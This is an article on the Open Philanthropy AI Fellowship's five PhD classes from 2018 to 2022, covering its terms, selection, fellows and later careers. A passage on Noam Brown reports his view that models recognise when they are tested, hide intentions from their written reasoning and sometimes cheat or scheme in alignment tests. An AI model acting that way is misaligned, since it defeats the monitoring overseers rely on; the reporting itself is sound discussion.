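# The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship and its five classes of PhD students, 2018 to 2022

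## What the fellowship offered, who ran it and how fellows were chosen

The Open Phil AI Fellowship paid for the doctoral studies of about forty students of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, ran the programme and announced five classes of fellows, one a year from 2018 to 2022. It hoped that strong young researchers, given money and freedom in their work, would turn their attention to the harm that very capable AI systems might one day cause.

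### The funder and its reasons

Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky told the story at an event in December 2017 (transcript in GiveWell, 2018). He and his colleagues had met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who wanted to give away a very large fortune, possibly billions of dollars, within their lifetimes. They settled on "hits-based giving", which meant backing many ventures, expecting a lot of them to fail, and counting on a few large successes to justify the rest. Staff looked for problems that were important, short of other funders and open to progress. They then hired a specialist for each and largely deferred to that person, so whoever held the AI post had considerable freedom. Karnofsky and Tuna approved the grants, but they had to be convinced of only about half of a specialist's spending. For another 40%, they only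 had to see how somebody better informed might favour the grant, and they approved the last tenth unless they saw a major red flag.

The organisation had worked on AI safety since 2015. Few philanthropists were active in the field then, according to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. In 2016 its staff estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They thought the most likely result was a large gain in human welfare, but they also saw a global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm great enough to permanently worsen humanity's future or end it.

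In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, explained what this meant for grant-making. He asked his audience to compare two worlds. In the first, transformative AI arrives as something of a surprise, and hardly anyone has made a career of thinking about its long-run effects. In the second, such people have existed for years, in lively fields where they criticise each other's work. Dewey thought good outcomes were much more likely in the second, so the plan was field-building, which meant funding to increase the number and skill of people working on the problem. This was also practical, because a funder can't run repeated trials on the long-term course of civilisation but can at least measure whether a field is growing. Dewey granted that growth might be the wrong goal.

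He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy did not know how to build a field around the strategic side of AI, such as arms races between governments or companies. The technical side looked easier, because machine learning departments already had people with the right skills. Until then, the money had reached students mainly through their professors. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* put the year's AI grants at about $40 million, including $30 million to the AI developer OpenAI and $6.5 million for three technical safety grants, two of them to university groups at Berkeley and Stanford. Dewey wanted to pay students directly as well. Fellowships were a major source of support for machine learning students, and he expected much of the best research to come from people who had started on these questions early and been free to try many approaches.

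Dewey argued that doctoral students already have most of the skills they need, so getting them started at once is among the quickest ways to produce experts, even though a PhD takes about five years and transformative AI might be close. He did not claim to know how hard the technical problem was. Some researchers had told him that the ordinary work of making AI useful would solve it, while others had said that work on it was overdue. He thought little would be lost if the field grew and the problem then proved easy. He called himself "quite bullish" on the fellowship and said it would be experimental, since Open Philanthropy had never run one.

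Open Philanthropy first called for applications to an "AI Fellows Program" in 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, shared the call in its newsletter on 24 September (MIRI 2017). The deadline had just passed when Karnofsky spoke on 4 December. He said the program was meant to let junior researchers build careers around AI safety "and not just around AI capabilities".

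### Money and freedom

The last version of Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship* page gives the fullest account of the terms. Each fellow received a stipend of $40,000 a year, another $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research expenses, and payment of tuition and fees. Support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, and Open Philanthropy might renew it after that. A student chosen at the very start would receive $250,000 over five years on top of tuition, and one with two years left would receive $100,000. The amounts were the same in Rutgers GradFund's listing for the round that closed in October 2019 and in the 2020 and 2021 calls for applications.

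The funding came with few conditions. Open Philanthropy did not require internships or restrict where fellows could do them, and it placed no intellectual-property restrictions on their research. Fellows could take the funding to another research group or university, or defer it during an internship. Staff promised to do their best to continue supporting any fellow who wanted to leave academia and do independent research.

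Anyone who expected to be in a full-time AI or machine learning PhD could apply, in any country and at any stage, including undergraduates applying to PhD programs and students switching from another subject. Fifth-year students could get support one year at a time. Open Philanthropy also invited students who already had funding to apply if the fellowship's mission and community appealed to them. The fellowship was unlikely to determine whether these students did a PhD, but it could give them independence from other funders' conditions and a chance to get to know the other fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), which announced the first class, described plans for gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could learn about each other's work and meet other researchers with similar interests.

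### From application to award

In the later rounds, applications closed in the last week of October. Applicants submitted a two-page personal research statement, not counting references, a CV, and up to three letters of recommendation. The 2021 call allowed an extra week for the letters. In the statement, students had to explain which research topics interested them and why, and connect their work to the global catastrophic risks that worried Open Philanthropy.

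In the final version of the process, two staff members, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, read the statements with a small number of outside machine learning researchers whom Open Philanthropy did not name. The page warned applicants that Beckstead and Bergal were familiar with the broad outlines of the field but were not experts in any one part of it. It still helped applicants to be concrete, because a word such as "generalization" means different things to different researchers, and details of past or planned experiments helped the readers see what an applicant had in mind.

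The staff thought a student's motives and reasoning could be more informative than immediate research plans. A statement could succeed by proposing work that the readers thought directly valuable, or by showing that the student was reasoning carefully about how the research related to catastrophic risk. The statement was not binding, and fellows could change topic within AI whenever they liked. Open Philanthropy was selecting people rather than projects, and it partly favored those who had already thought about its concerns, which makes it harder to tell what the money changed.

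Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) reported that four of 397 applicants became fellows that year. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, though by the last version of the page all applicants were automatically considered for a separate early-career funding programme. The page doesn't mention interviews or scoring, or how the outside researchers' opinions were weighed against those of the staff, so an outsider cannot tell who made the decisions in practice.

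To help applicants, the staff published a list of sample topics gathered from technical advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford and from other researchers. The list centred on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems robustly try to do what their designers intended, even when those systems are far more capable than people. The staff considered how powerful systems built with the methods then in common use might go wrong, and what research would help. Most of the topics fell into three groups.

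Reward learning concerns goals too complicated to write down. A system told only to maximise the money in a bank account might commit crimes to do it, so researchers would like systems to learn from people what those people want. One method is to have people judge a system's actions and train it to choose the actions it predicts they will approve of. The staff explained that this is difficult because people may be poor judges of actions much better than any they would have thought of themselves.

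Reliability covered research on systems that meet situations unlike those in their training. The standard case is adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a model go wrong. Dewey had shown one, a doctored picture of a panda, in his talk. Interpretability, the third area, is the study of a model's internal workings. If people could inspect the objective a system had learned, they might be able to tell, before relying on the system, whether that objective would lead to good behaviour. In 2017 Dewey had named reward learning and reliability as the priorities, but not interpretability.

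The staff did not want the list to limit students, and they expected fellows to find directions that were not on it. They admitted that its citations leaned towards recent papers, deep learning and authors they had talked to.

### Who was in charge

Dewey ran the fellowship for most of its life. He was the grant investigator, the staff member who examines a grant and recommends it, for the classes of 2018, 2019 and April 2021. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019), published by Open Philanthropy, lists him in that role for the 2019 class. He shared the role with Catherine Olsson in 2020, according to Open Philanthropy's page for that year. Around then, the technical AI team consisted of Dewey, Olsson and Bergal, who gave it half her time. Beckstead managed the team alongside other duties.

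Dewey, a programme officer, had left Open Philanthropy by May 2021, when it began funding him as an outside grantee. It gave him $175,000 for an alignment project, with Beckstead as investigator, and Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022* (2022) records a further $175,000. Olsson and Beckstead also left for other roles by the end of 2021. For a time no single person led the work. Karnofsky handled the larger technical grants, and Bergal handled the smaller ones, including the fellowship.

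Bergal (2021) announced the last round in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a call posted to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list on 15 October, two weeks before the deadline. On her Effective Altruism Forum profile, under the name abergal, she said she spent half her time on AI and the other half building the community of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy (2022) named no grant investigator on the page for the resulting class. The programme page still listed Beckstead as a reader, but he may have left before the readers finished that autumn's statements.

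### A narrower aim

Open Philanthropy described what it wanted from fellows in two rather different ways. On the class pages, from 2018 to 2022, the staff said they had picked students who were academically excellent, knew the technical side well, reasoned carefully, and wanted to put the "long-term, large-scale impacts of AI" at the centre of their work. These criteria were broad enough to include a student worried about what AI will do to courts or labour markets. The October 2020 call, which survives in UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), was about as broad. It asked for interest in "positive outcomes from transformative AI" and welcomed students working on any AI research topic.

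While she worked on the programme, Catherine Olsson corrected a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who had assumed the fellows were beginners in AI safety research, replying that they were "mostly not". Open Philanthropy funded such people separately. In 2018, for example, Dewey also recommended about $159,000 in scholarships for two students, which Open Philanthropy described as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". The fellowship's class announcements contain no similar language.

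The selection test is stricter on the last programme page. Fellows must be interested in research that makes it less likely that advanced AI will pose a global catastrophic risk, and the staff want a "compelling case" that an applicant's future work will do so. Any topic is still allowed if the student can make that case, but an interest in AI's effects on society would no longer have been enough by itself. The change was limited, since the older class pages already placed the fellowship under the funder's work on AI risk, and the newer text still lets careful reasoning make up for an unpromising research plan.

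It is uncertain when the wording changed. The October 2020 call has the older text, so the change came later. The new page lists Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, among the groups working on alignment, so its final form dates from 2021 or later. Bergal's call of October 2021 and the class page of April 2022 still use the phrase "long-term, large-scale impacts". The staff may have rewritten the programme page after those notices, or they may have rewritten it earlier and kept using a familiar phrase elsewhere. The earlier rewrite would fit with Beckstead's appearance as a reader. Staff can also revise a web page in pieces, so neither the mention of Anthropic nor the continued use of the older phrase settles the date.

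### The pause and afterwards

The programme ended with a notice on the same page that the fellowship would take no new applications "this year" and was "on pause until further notice". The notice is undated and gives no reason. The last known call was in October 2021 and the last class was in April 2022, so the first round the notice could have stopped was the one due in autumn 2022.

A staff shortage is the most likely explanation, though Open Philanthropy did not give it as one. Ajeya Cotra began making technical AI safety grants in the autumn of 2022 and spent her first months on researchers who had lost promised funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Until October 2023 she was the only person there working primarily on technical safety grants, while the AI governance and biosecurity teams had five people each. She had no time to run open calls, and by then her programme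 had closed most of its older schemes and was starting almost afresh. A fellowship that drew nearly 400 applications a year would have been a lot of work for one person. Lack of money is a weaker explanation, because technical safety grants came to roughly $25 million in 2022, considerably more than in any of the previous several years.

The shortage continued, and Favaloro, who later built a second technical team at the funder, wrote that limited capacity to make grants had held back its work in this area, though he was also somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Spending then grew quickly, but the fellowship stayed paused. Berger and Oehlsen point to a $40 million call for technical safety proposals, and according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a notice for trainee grant-makers, the technical team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025.

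In 2026 PhD students can still get money from the funder through a general scheme, Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. It covers graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and career changes for people at any stage who want to reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future. Its example applicants include a final-year undergraduate who wants to do a master's degree or PhD in machine learning to work on AI risk. Cecil Abungu received a grant from the scheme towards a Cambridge doctorate on law and AI.

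The scheme has no annual class and no set stipend. Students can apply at any time of year with a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a budget, a CV and a transcript. Staff aim to reply within about six weeks. In May 2026 they began assessing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs similar grants, for several weeks. The biggest difference from the fellowship, which invited students with funding of their own, is that Coefficient Giving may turn down a promising student who has equivalent support from elsewhere, because it wants its money to make a difference. It also asks recipients to report other income.

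The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that helped fund some of the 2022 fellows, has run its own PhD fellowship in AI existential safety since 2021. It is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme.

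## The five classes in the grant records, 2018 to 2022

Open Philanthropy entered one grant per class in its public database and published a page for each class with the fellows' names and short biographies. Together, these records list 41 students and a total cost of about $8.71 million.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Share accepted | Recorded sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | under 3.9% | $1,245,000 |
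| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | under 4.6% | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | under 2.7% | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 5 named | 397 | 1.3% | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not stated | unknown | $1,840,000 |
| Total | 41 | | | $8,710,000 |

All of these sums are estimates, because Open Philanthropy was promising to pay for years of study in several countries and could not know future tuition fees or exchange rates. From 2019, it said it might update the figures as costs became final. The average per fellow ranged from about $167,000 in 2022 to about $291,000 in 2019. Fellows joined at different stages of the PhD, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the terms changed.

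Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, while the classes stayed small. Over the first four rounds, less than 2.7% of applicants became fellows (30 of more than 1,130).

### Where the records disagree

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists the fellowship among its own grants. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) and its pages for the 2020 and 2022 classes list the same sums as Open Philanthropy's records. This is weak confirmation, since the foundation reused Open Philanthropy's text almost word for word.

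Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) announces $1,000,000 for four researchers but lists five. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) gives five researchers and $1,300,000. Probably a fifth fellow joined after the announcement, and the staff added a biography without correcting the number or the sum. Open Philanthropy (2021) still gave the number as four in a newsletter that July. The $300,000 difference is about right for one more student, since five years of stipend and expenses came to $250,000 before tuition. The list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show who joined last.

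Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) gives the sum for 2018 as $1,135,000, which is $110,000 less than the $1,245,000 in Open Philanthropy's own records. The lower figure looks like the original one, because the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*, a news item about one of the seven fellows, also gave "about $1.1 million". Open Philanthropy presumably raised its estimate later, and Good Ventures did not update its figure.

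The discrepancies make little difference to the programme's total, which is $8.9 million by Good Ventures' figures and $9.01 million if the higher sum is used for both disputed years.

### The classes of 2018 and 2019

Two members of the first class had already helped build well-known AI systems, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018). Noam Brown, at Carnegie Mellon, worked on strategic reasoning in games where players cannot see everything. He had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker, and had won a best paper award in 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Chris Maddison, at Oxford, was doing his doctoral work on mathematical tools for fitting large and flexible models. He was a founding member of the AlphaGo project, which produced DeepMind's Go-playing program, and was already a research scientist at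 the company. He had won a NIPS best paper award in 2014.

Aditi Raghunathan, in her second year at Stanford, wanted to make machine learning provably reliable and fair, even when an adversary was trying to break it. Felix Berkenkamp, at ETH Zurich, worked on robots that learn safely in uncertain surroundings, with theoretical guarantees. Jon Gauthier, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built computational models of how people acquire and understand language, and had spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI. Michael Janner was about to start at Berkeley, where he hoped to reproduce people's flexible problem-solving in machines.

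Ruth Fong, at Oxford, studied the internal representations of neural networks. She told the University of Oxford that interpretability was necessary for understanding failures "such as AI reflecting human biases", and that she hoped to reduce the risks of AI partly by encouraging diversity among the people who develop it. Her selection shows how broadly the staff read "long-term, large-scale impacts" in the first year, since bias is a very different concern from global catastrophe.

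The 2019 class was similarly mixed. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) describes Aidan Gomez of Oxford as trying to scale single neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. He was a student researcher at Google Brain, where he had earlier worked with Geoffrey Hinton and Łukasz Kaiser, and he led FOR.ai, a group that brought academic and industry researchers together. Enlarging models is capabilities research by most definitions, though his biography also mentions a "humanist stance" on the risks of machine learning.

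Smitha Milli, in her second year at Berkeley, worked on problems much closer to the funder's concerns. She wanted systems to be more "value-aligned" and studied why this is hard when people behave irrationally or change their behaviour to influence a system's decisions. Siddharth Karamcheti, about to start at Stanford, wanted to build agents that understand language, work with people and act safely in different environments.

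At MIT, Andrew Ilyas was interested in robust and reliable learning systems and the principles behind modern methods, and Julius Adebayo was interested in provable ways to make systems reliable while respecting constraints such as privacy and fairness. At Berkeley, Lydia T. Liu worked on theory for algorithms that perform reliably and have good long-term effects on society, and Max Simchowitz studied problems in which a learner's decisions affect the data it sees next. Both had shared in a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2018. At Stanford, Pratyusha "Ria" Kalluri worked on interpretability and on conceptual reasoning inside models, which she believed could help bring about a "more radical and equitable AI future".

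### The classes of 2020 and 2021

Open Philanthropy chose ten students in 2020. Dan Hendrycks, in his second year at Berkeley, was trying to break safe AI down into concrete components. He measured how models perform in situations unlike their training and built tasks to test their alignment with human values. Ethan Perez, at New York University, was looking for ways to train systems to answer questions that people cannot. He thought the usual method, supervised learning, could not do this even in principle, because it relies on examples that somebody can already answer.

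Four more were at Stanford. Alex Tamkin studied systems that learn general-purpose representations of the world without labelled examples. Cody Coleman wanted to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce and had worked on DAWNBench and MLPerf, two benchmarks for machine learning hardware and software. Peter Henderson worked on robust decision-making systems based on causal inference, on reproducible evaluation, and on the use of machine learning in law and government. Stanislav Fort worked on the scientific understanding of deep learning and on its uses in physics, from X-ray astrophysics to quantum computing.

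Clare Lyle, at Oxford, worked on the theory of generalisation, which concerns why trained models succeed or fail on data outside their training set. Dami Choi, at Toronto, wanted to make neural network training faster, more reliable and easier to interpret. Maddison, from the first class, was one of her supervisors. Frances Ding, at Berkeley, worked on reliable systems with fair social effects. Leqi Liu, at Carnegie Mellon, wanted systems to infer people's preferences from their behaviour and help them reach their goals, and drew on social science theory.

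Open Philanthropy listed five people for 2021. Collin Burns, about to start at Berkeley, wanted to make AI trustworthy and aligned with human values, and was especially interested in using language to control and interpret models. Tan Zhi-Xuan, at MIT, worked on inferring people's goals and values with models that account for the limits of human reasoning. Meena Jagadeesan, a first-year student at Berkeley, developed theory for systems that affect the economy and society around them, including the incentives they create. Jesse Mu, at Stanford, used language to make models easier to interpret and better at generalising. Jared Quincy Davis, also at Stanford, wanted to extend advances like those behind AlphaGo to complicated real-world problems, because he hoped AI would speed up technological progress.

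### The class of 2022 and its second funder

The last class was the largest. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) marks five of the eleven names with an asterisk, because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of their fellowships:

- Cynthia Chen, about to start at ETH Zurich, wanted AI to follow human preferences where mistakes are costly and people give little feedback.
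- Erik Jenner, about to start at Berkeley, wanted methods of alignment that would still work on arbitrarily powerful systems.
- Johannes Treutlein, also about to start at Berkeley, studied how to keep AI safe as its capabilities grow, and in particular how to train models whose objectives hold up in unfamiliar situations.
- Usman Anwar, at Cambridge, studied what makes human-aligned systems difficult to build and how people could communicate complex or changing preferences to them.
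- Zhijing Jin, at the Max Planck Institute and ETH Zurich, used causal inference to make language models more robust and explainable, and worked on aligning them with human values.

Open Philanthropy mistakenly called the five "Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellows". The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists them among its doctoral fellows, and Chen and Jin, writing as members of the 2022 class, recommended the doctoral and postdoctoral schemes on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), an outside panel of 25 academics considered almost 100 applications and picked eight doctoral fellows and one postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon. Open Philanthropy therefore shared the cost of five of the institute's first eight PhD students. The two funders offered nearly the same terms.

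The institute had a narrower purpose, however. It funds work on "AI existential safety", which it defines as research that could help prevent a catastrophe such as human extinction. Under its current definition, work on discrimination or on making AI more capable counts only if it is part of a coherent plan for reducing that risk. Several of Open Philanthropy's earlier fellows would have had to explain how their research fit such a plan.

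The split also helps explain the low average for 2022. If the $1,840,000 covers only Open Philanthropy's share, it paid for the equivalent of eight and a half fellowships at about $216,000 each, close to the 2020 average of $230,000.

The other six fellows had no asterisk. Adam Gleave, in his fifth year at Berkeley, had shown that a game-playing agent can make an opponent fail by behaving in ways that look random, and had developed a method for checking the reward functions that AI systems learn. Cassidy Laidlaw, also at Berkeley, worked on aligning AI with human values and deferred his fellowship until 2023. Lauro Langosco, at Cambridge, named alignment as his main interest. Maksym Andriushchenko, at EPFL in Switzerland, worked on defences against adversarial inputs and had co-developed RobustBench, a standard test of such defences. Daniel Kunin, at Stanford, used tools from physics to explain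 how neural networks learn. Qian Huang, also at Stanford, tried to bring machine reasoning closer to human reasoning.

### Universities, experience and aims

Berkeley supplied 12 of the 41 fellows and Stanford 11, together more than half. MIT and Oxford had four each. Thirty of the fellows were at American universities, and most of the others were in Britain or Switzerland. Moritz Hardt at Berkeley advised four of the fellows: Lydia Liu, Milli, Ding and Jagadeesan. Open Philanthropy had already made grants to research groups at Berkeley and Stanford. But it did not publish where its applicants studied, so outsiders cannot tell whether its reviewers favoured these departments or simply received more applications from them.

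Many of the students also had impressive records when they applied. According to their biographies, nine had worked or trained at OpenAI or at the AI labs of companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. Any later success is therefore weak evidence that the fellowship helped them.

The biographies also give a rough measure of how closely the fellows' aims matched the funder's. A biography counts here if it names alignment, human values or safety as an aim of the fellow's own research. Close forms such as "aligned" and "safely" count only when they concern how an AI system should behave or what it should value. Robustness, fairness and interpretability do not count by themselves.

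By this rule, the count is one of seven in 2018 (Berkenkamp), two of eight in 2019 (Karamcheti and Milli), one of ten in 2020 (Hendrycks) and two of five in 2021 (Burns and Tan). In 2022 it is seven of eleven: Laidlaw, Langosco and all five students the Future of Life Institute co-funded. The share rose from 20% across the first four classes to 64% in the last. Three other cases are debatable. Leqi Liu wrote of preferences rather than values, Gleave mentioned "value learning" as a technique, and Huang wanted to align reasoning rather than goals. Including them raises the shares to 23% and 82%.

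The rise is large and is consistent with the stricter wording on the last version of the programme page, but much of it depends on the co-funded students. Of the six fellows in 2022 who were not co-funded, only two meet the rule, or four if the debatable cases are counted.

The rule also makes the early classes look further from the funder's interests than they were. It does not count Raghunathan, Fong, Ilyas and Adebayo, who each worked on reliability or interpretability, although the staff's list of sample topics included both. Nor does it count Perez, whose question was close to one the staff had raised about reward learning.

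## What the fellows did afterwards

By late 2026 some of the first fellows had held a doctorate for five years or more. The career figures here cover 12 of the 41 fellows: all seven from 2018, three of the eight from 2019, one each from 2020 and 2022, and none from 2021. A fellow's absence from the figures does not mean that they left AI research or would be hard to trace. Some of the other 29 may still be students, since Open Philanthropy chose several members of the 2022 class before they had started their PhDs.

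| Main post | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Company, mainly on work other than AI safety | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Company the fellow co-founded | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Safety non-profit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fellows covered | 7 of 7 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 11 | 12 |

None of the twelve fellows has a safety job at an AI company, but the fellows most likely to have taken one are mostly from classes that the table barely covers.

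### Building more capable systems

Two members of the first class went to OpenAI. According to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, one of them, Noam Brown, shares credit for o1. This was OpenAI's first reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

In *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) explains the idea behind such models. He attributes most of AI's progress since 2019 to more data and computing power. Developers had used that computing power mainly for training. A ChatGPT query without reasoning still cost less than a cent, so there was room to use far more computing power to answer questions.

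The slides then turn to computer poker, where research groups met every year and came to compete by building ever larger models. In 2015, Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon had its program Claudico play 80,000 hands against four top professionals, with $120,000 in prize money to motivate the humans. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets in each hand) per hundred hands. A later program, Libratus, beat such players.

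In the September podcast interview *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) asked Brown about AI research done by AI, and how anyone would know that the models were aligned before it began. 许's Chinese report of the conversation, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, gives his answers in some detail. OpenAI had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, using about 10,000 AI agents that ran for 88 hours. Brown attributed at most a tenth of the success to the use of many agents and the rest to the strength of the underlying model.

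The speed had surprised him too. He measures a mathematical task by how long it takes a person, and by that measure the tasks AI could do had grown about tenfold a year, from school problems that take five seconds to Olympiad problems that take 100 minutes. Extending the trend, he had expected AI to solve a Millennium problem around 2028.

Brown did not expect AI research to become a hundred times faster overnight. Mathematics mostly needs thought, but machine learning researchers have to train models and wait for results, often one experiment after another. He considered a threefold speed-up enormous, though he thought it could be as low as 50% or as high as tenfold.

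Brown was more worried about alignment. He said that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can control what their written reasoning shows. If developers punish bad intentions that appear in that reasoning, they may only teach a model to hide them. Brown thought that monitoring and sandboxes (closed environments for running models) could give developers more time but could not replace a solution. He also wanted models to cheat or scheme in none, or almost none, of their alignment tests, and considered 1% too high.

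In November 2026 Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* reported that Brown was advising promising students to join AI labs before finishing their degrees. He said people hired that way had performed exceptionally well. His advice contrasts with the purpose of the fellowship he once held, which paid people to finish their PhDs.

Michael Janner, the other fellow at OpenAI, earned his doctorate at Berkeley. He lists his work at OpenAI as large-scale language modelling, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ChatGPT.

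Aidan Gomez, from the 2019 class, co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere and runs it. Open Philanthropy had created the fellowship partly because it took seriously the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Of the twelve, Gomez has departed furthest in public from the funder's view of the risks. He called debates about human extinction from AI an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*).

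In 2026 he spoke about who controls AI. According to Nolan's *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (2026), he had planned for years in case foreign governments suddenly cut off access to the best models. In September he argued that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be left in charge of making AI safe (The Canadian Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026).

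Gomez has a commercial interest in both arguments, because his company, Cohere, sells "sovereign AI", systems that a government or business can run under its own control. In October Cohere announced a proposed purchase of AISLE, which builds autonomous systems that find and repair unknown security flaws in critical software. This is safety work of a kind, but it does not address alignment.

### Reliability and interpretability

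A larger group kept working on models that fail in unfamiliar conditions or that nobody can explain. Aditi Raghunathan was a postdoc at Berkeley and then became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon. In 2022 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, made her an early-career fellow for a project on systems that have to work well outside the controlled settings where researchers build them. Her broader aim, according to her profile at TWIML AI, a podcast network, is to find the root causes of failures in the most advanced models and develop principled ways of making them more reliable and safer. She also won a 2026 Sloan fellowship, an award for early-career scientists, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows*.

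Andrew Ilyas has looked for the causes of models' behaviour in how they are made, mainly in their training data. Stanford's *A new Stein Fellow for 2024* announced his appointment and his plan to look for general principles that would make machine learning predictable enough for its users to trust. He may since have moved to Carnegie Mellon as an assistant professor, according to Wikipedia's *Draft:Andrew Ilyas*, which the site's reviewers declined in April 2026. He counts as an academic in either job.

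Ruth Fong and Julius Adebayo both work on interpretability. Fong has taught computer science at Princeton since 2021, mainly introductory courses. In her research, she develops techniques for understanding trained models and designs models that are interpretable from the start.

Adebayo has taken the second approach at Guide Labs, which he co-founded and leads as chief executive. In his essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised March 2026), he argues that taking apart finished models has produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. Guide Labs therefore builds its models for inspection from the start. MIT News relayed a TechCrunch report on the company's first large language model, in which every token, or fragment of text, can be traced to its origins in the training data.

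If the tracing works as described, users could find the source of a false statement. It would not necessarily reveal what objective the model had learned, which is what had interested Open Philanthropy's staff.

Felix Berkenkamp went into industry and continued his research on the same subject. Bosch lists him as a research scientist at its AI centre, but the listing is undated and he may have moved since. He works on systems that learn by trial and error and account for their own uncertainty, so that they need less data and stay within set limits while exploring. Safety in this sense means not breaking known constraints, which is a narrower problem than alignment.

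Maksym Andriushchenko, the only one of the twelve from the 2022 class, became a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute in Germany. As a student he had specialised in defending models against adversarial inputs.

Dami Choi, from the 2020 class, joined the technical staff of Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Her former supervisor, Chris Maddison, was a fellow from the 2018 class. His website lists six former PhD students. Choi and Daniel Johnson are at Transluce, and the other four went to companies, including Huawei and Isomorphic Labs.

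### Further from the funder's concerns

Maddison is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, which lists him as on leave. He studies how the structure of real-world data produces a model's abilities during training, and he wants to build systems for medicine and biology, where data is scarcer than text. Schmidt Sciences supports him through the same scheme that supports Raghunathan.

Jon Gauthier moved towards neuroscience. When Open Philanthropy chose him, he wrote on his website that he and Open Philanthropy would work together on "more interpretable, robust systems for language understanding" and on discussing the risks of AI. Some of his doctoral research concerned the robustness of language models. He lists a prize-winning 2023 paper, written with Koustuv Sinha and others, on whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when other text comes first.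 Random text made little difference, but when the earlier sentences shared the test sentence's structure, the models did significantly better if those sentences were grammatical and significantly worse if they were not.

Since September 2023 he has been a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, where he models how people understand and produce speech. In another paper from that year, he and Roger Levy compared a model of word recognition with electrical recordings from the scalps of people listening to a story. The brain's response to a surprising word was stronger when the listener needed more than about 150 milliseconds to recognise it. He uses some methods from AI in this research on the human brain.

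### How many work on safety

The number of fellows who work on safety depends heavily on how safety work is defined. A narrow definition includes people whose role or main research focuses on alignment or catastrophic risk. A broad one adds those working on robustness, interpretability, fairness and the social effects of AI.

One or two of the twelve qualify under the narrow rule. Choi qualifies if her job is mainly to examine AI systems for dangerous behaviour, as her employer's field suggests. Andriushchenko qualifies if he now mainly studies severe harm rather than ordinary error. Seven qualify under the broad rule, which adds Raghunathan, Fong, Berkenkamp, Ilyas and Adebayo. Brown, Janner, Gomez, Maddison and Gauthier qualify under neither.

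The broad rule includes three of the seven fellows from 2018, two of the three from 2019, and both Choi and Andriushchenko. The narrow rule includes nobody from 2018 or 2019.

The narrow figure is very probably too low for the programme as a whole. Thirteen fellows had biographies that named alignment, human values or safety as a research aim, and Berkenkamp is the only one of them among the twelve. The twelve do not include Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns or any of the seven 2022 fellows in that group. They also do not include Ethan Perez and Adam Gleave, whose interests were close to the funder's. The broad figure is also incomplete, since it leaves out Smitha Milli, Pratyusha Kalluri and Peter Henderson, who had all shown an interest in AI's effects on people and society.

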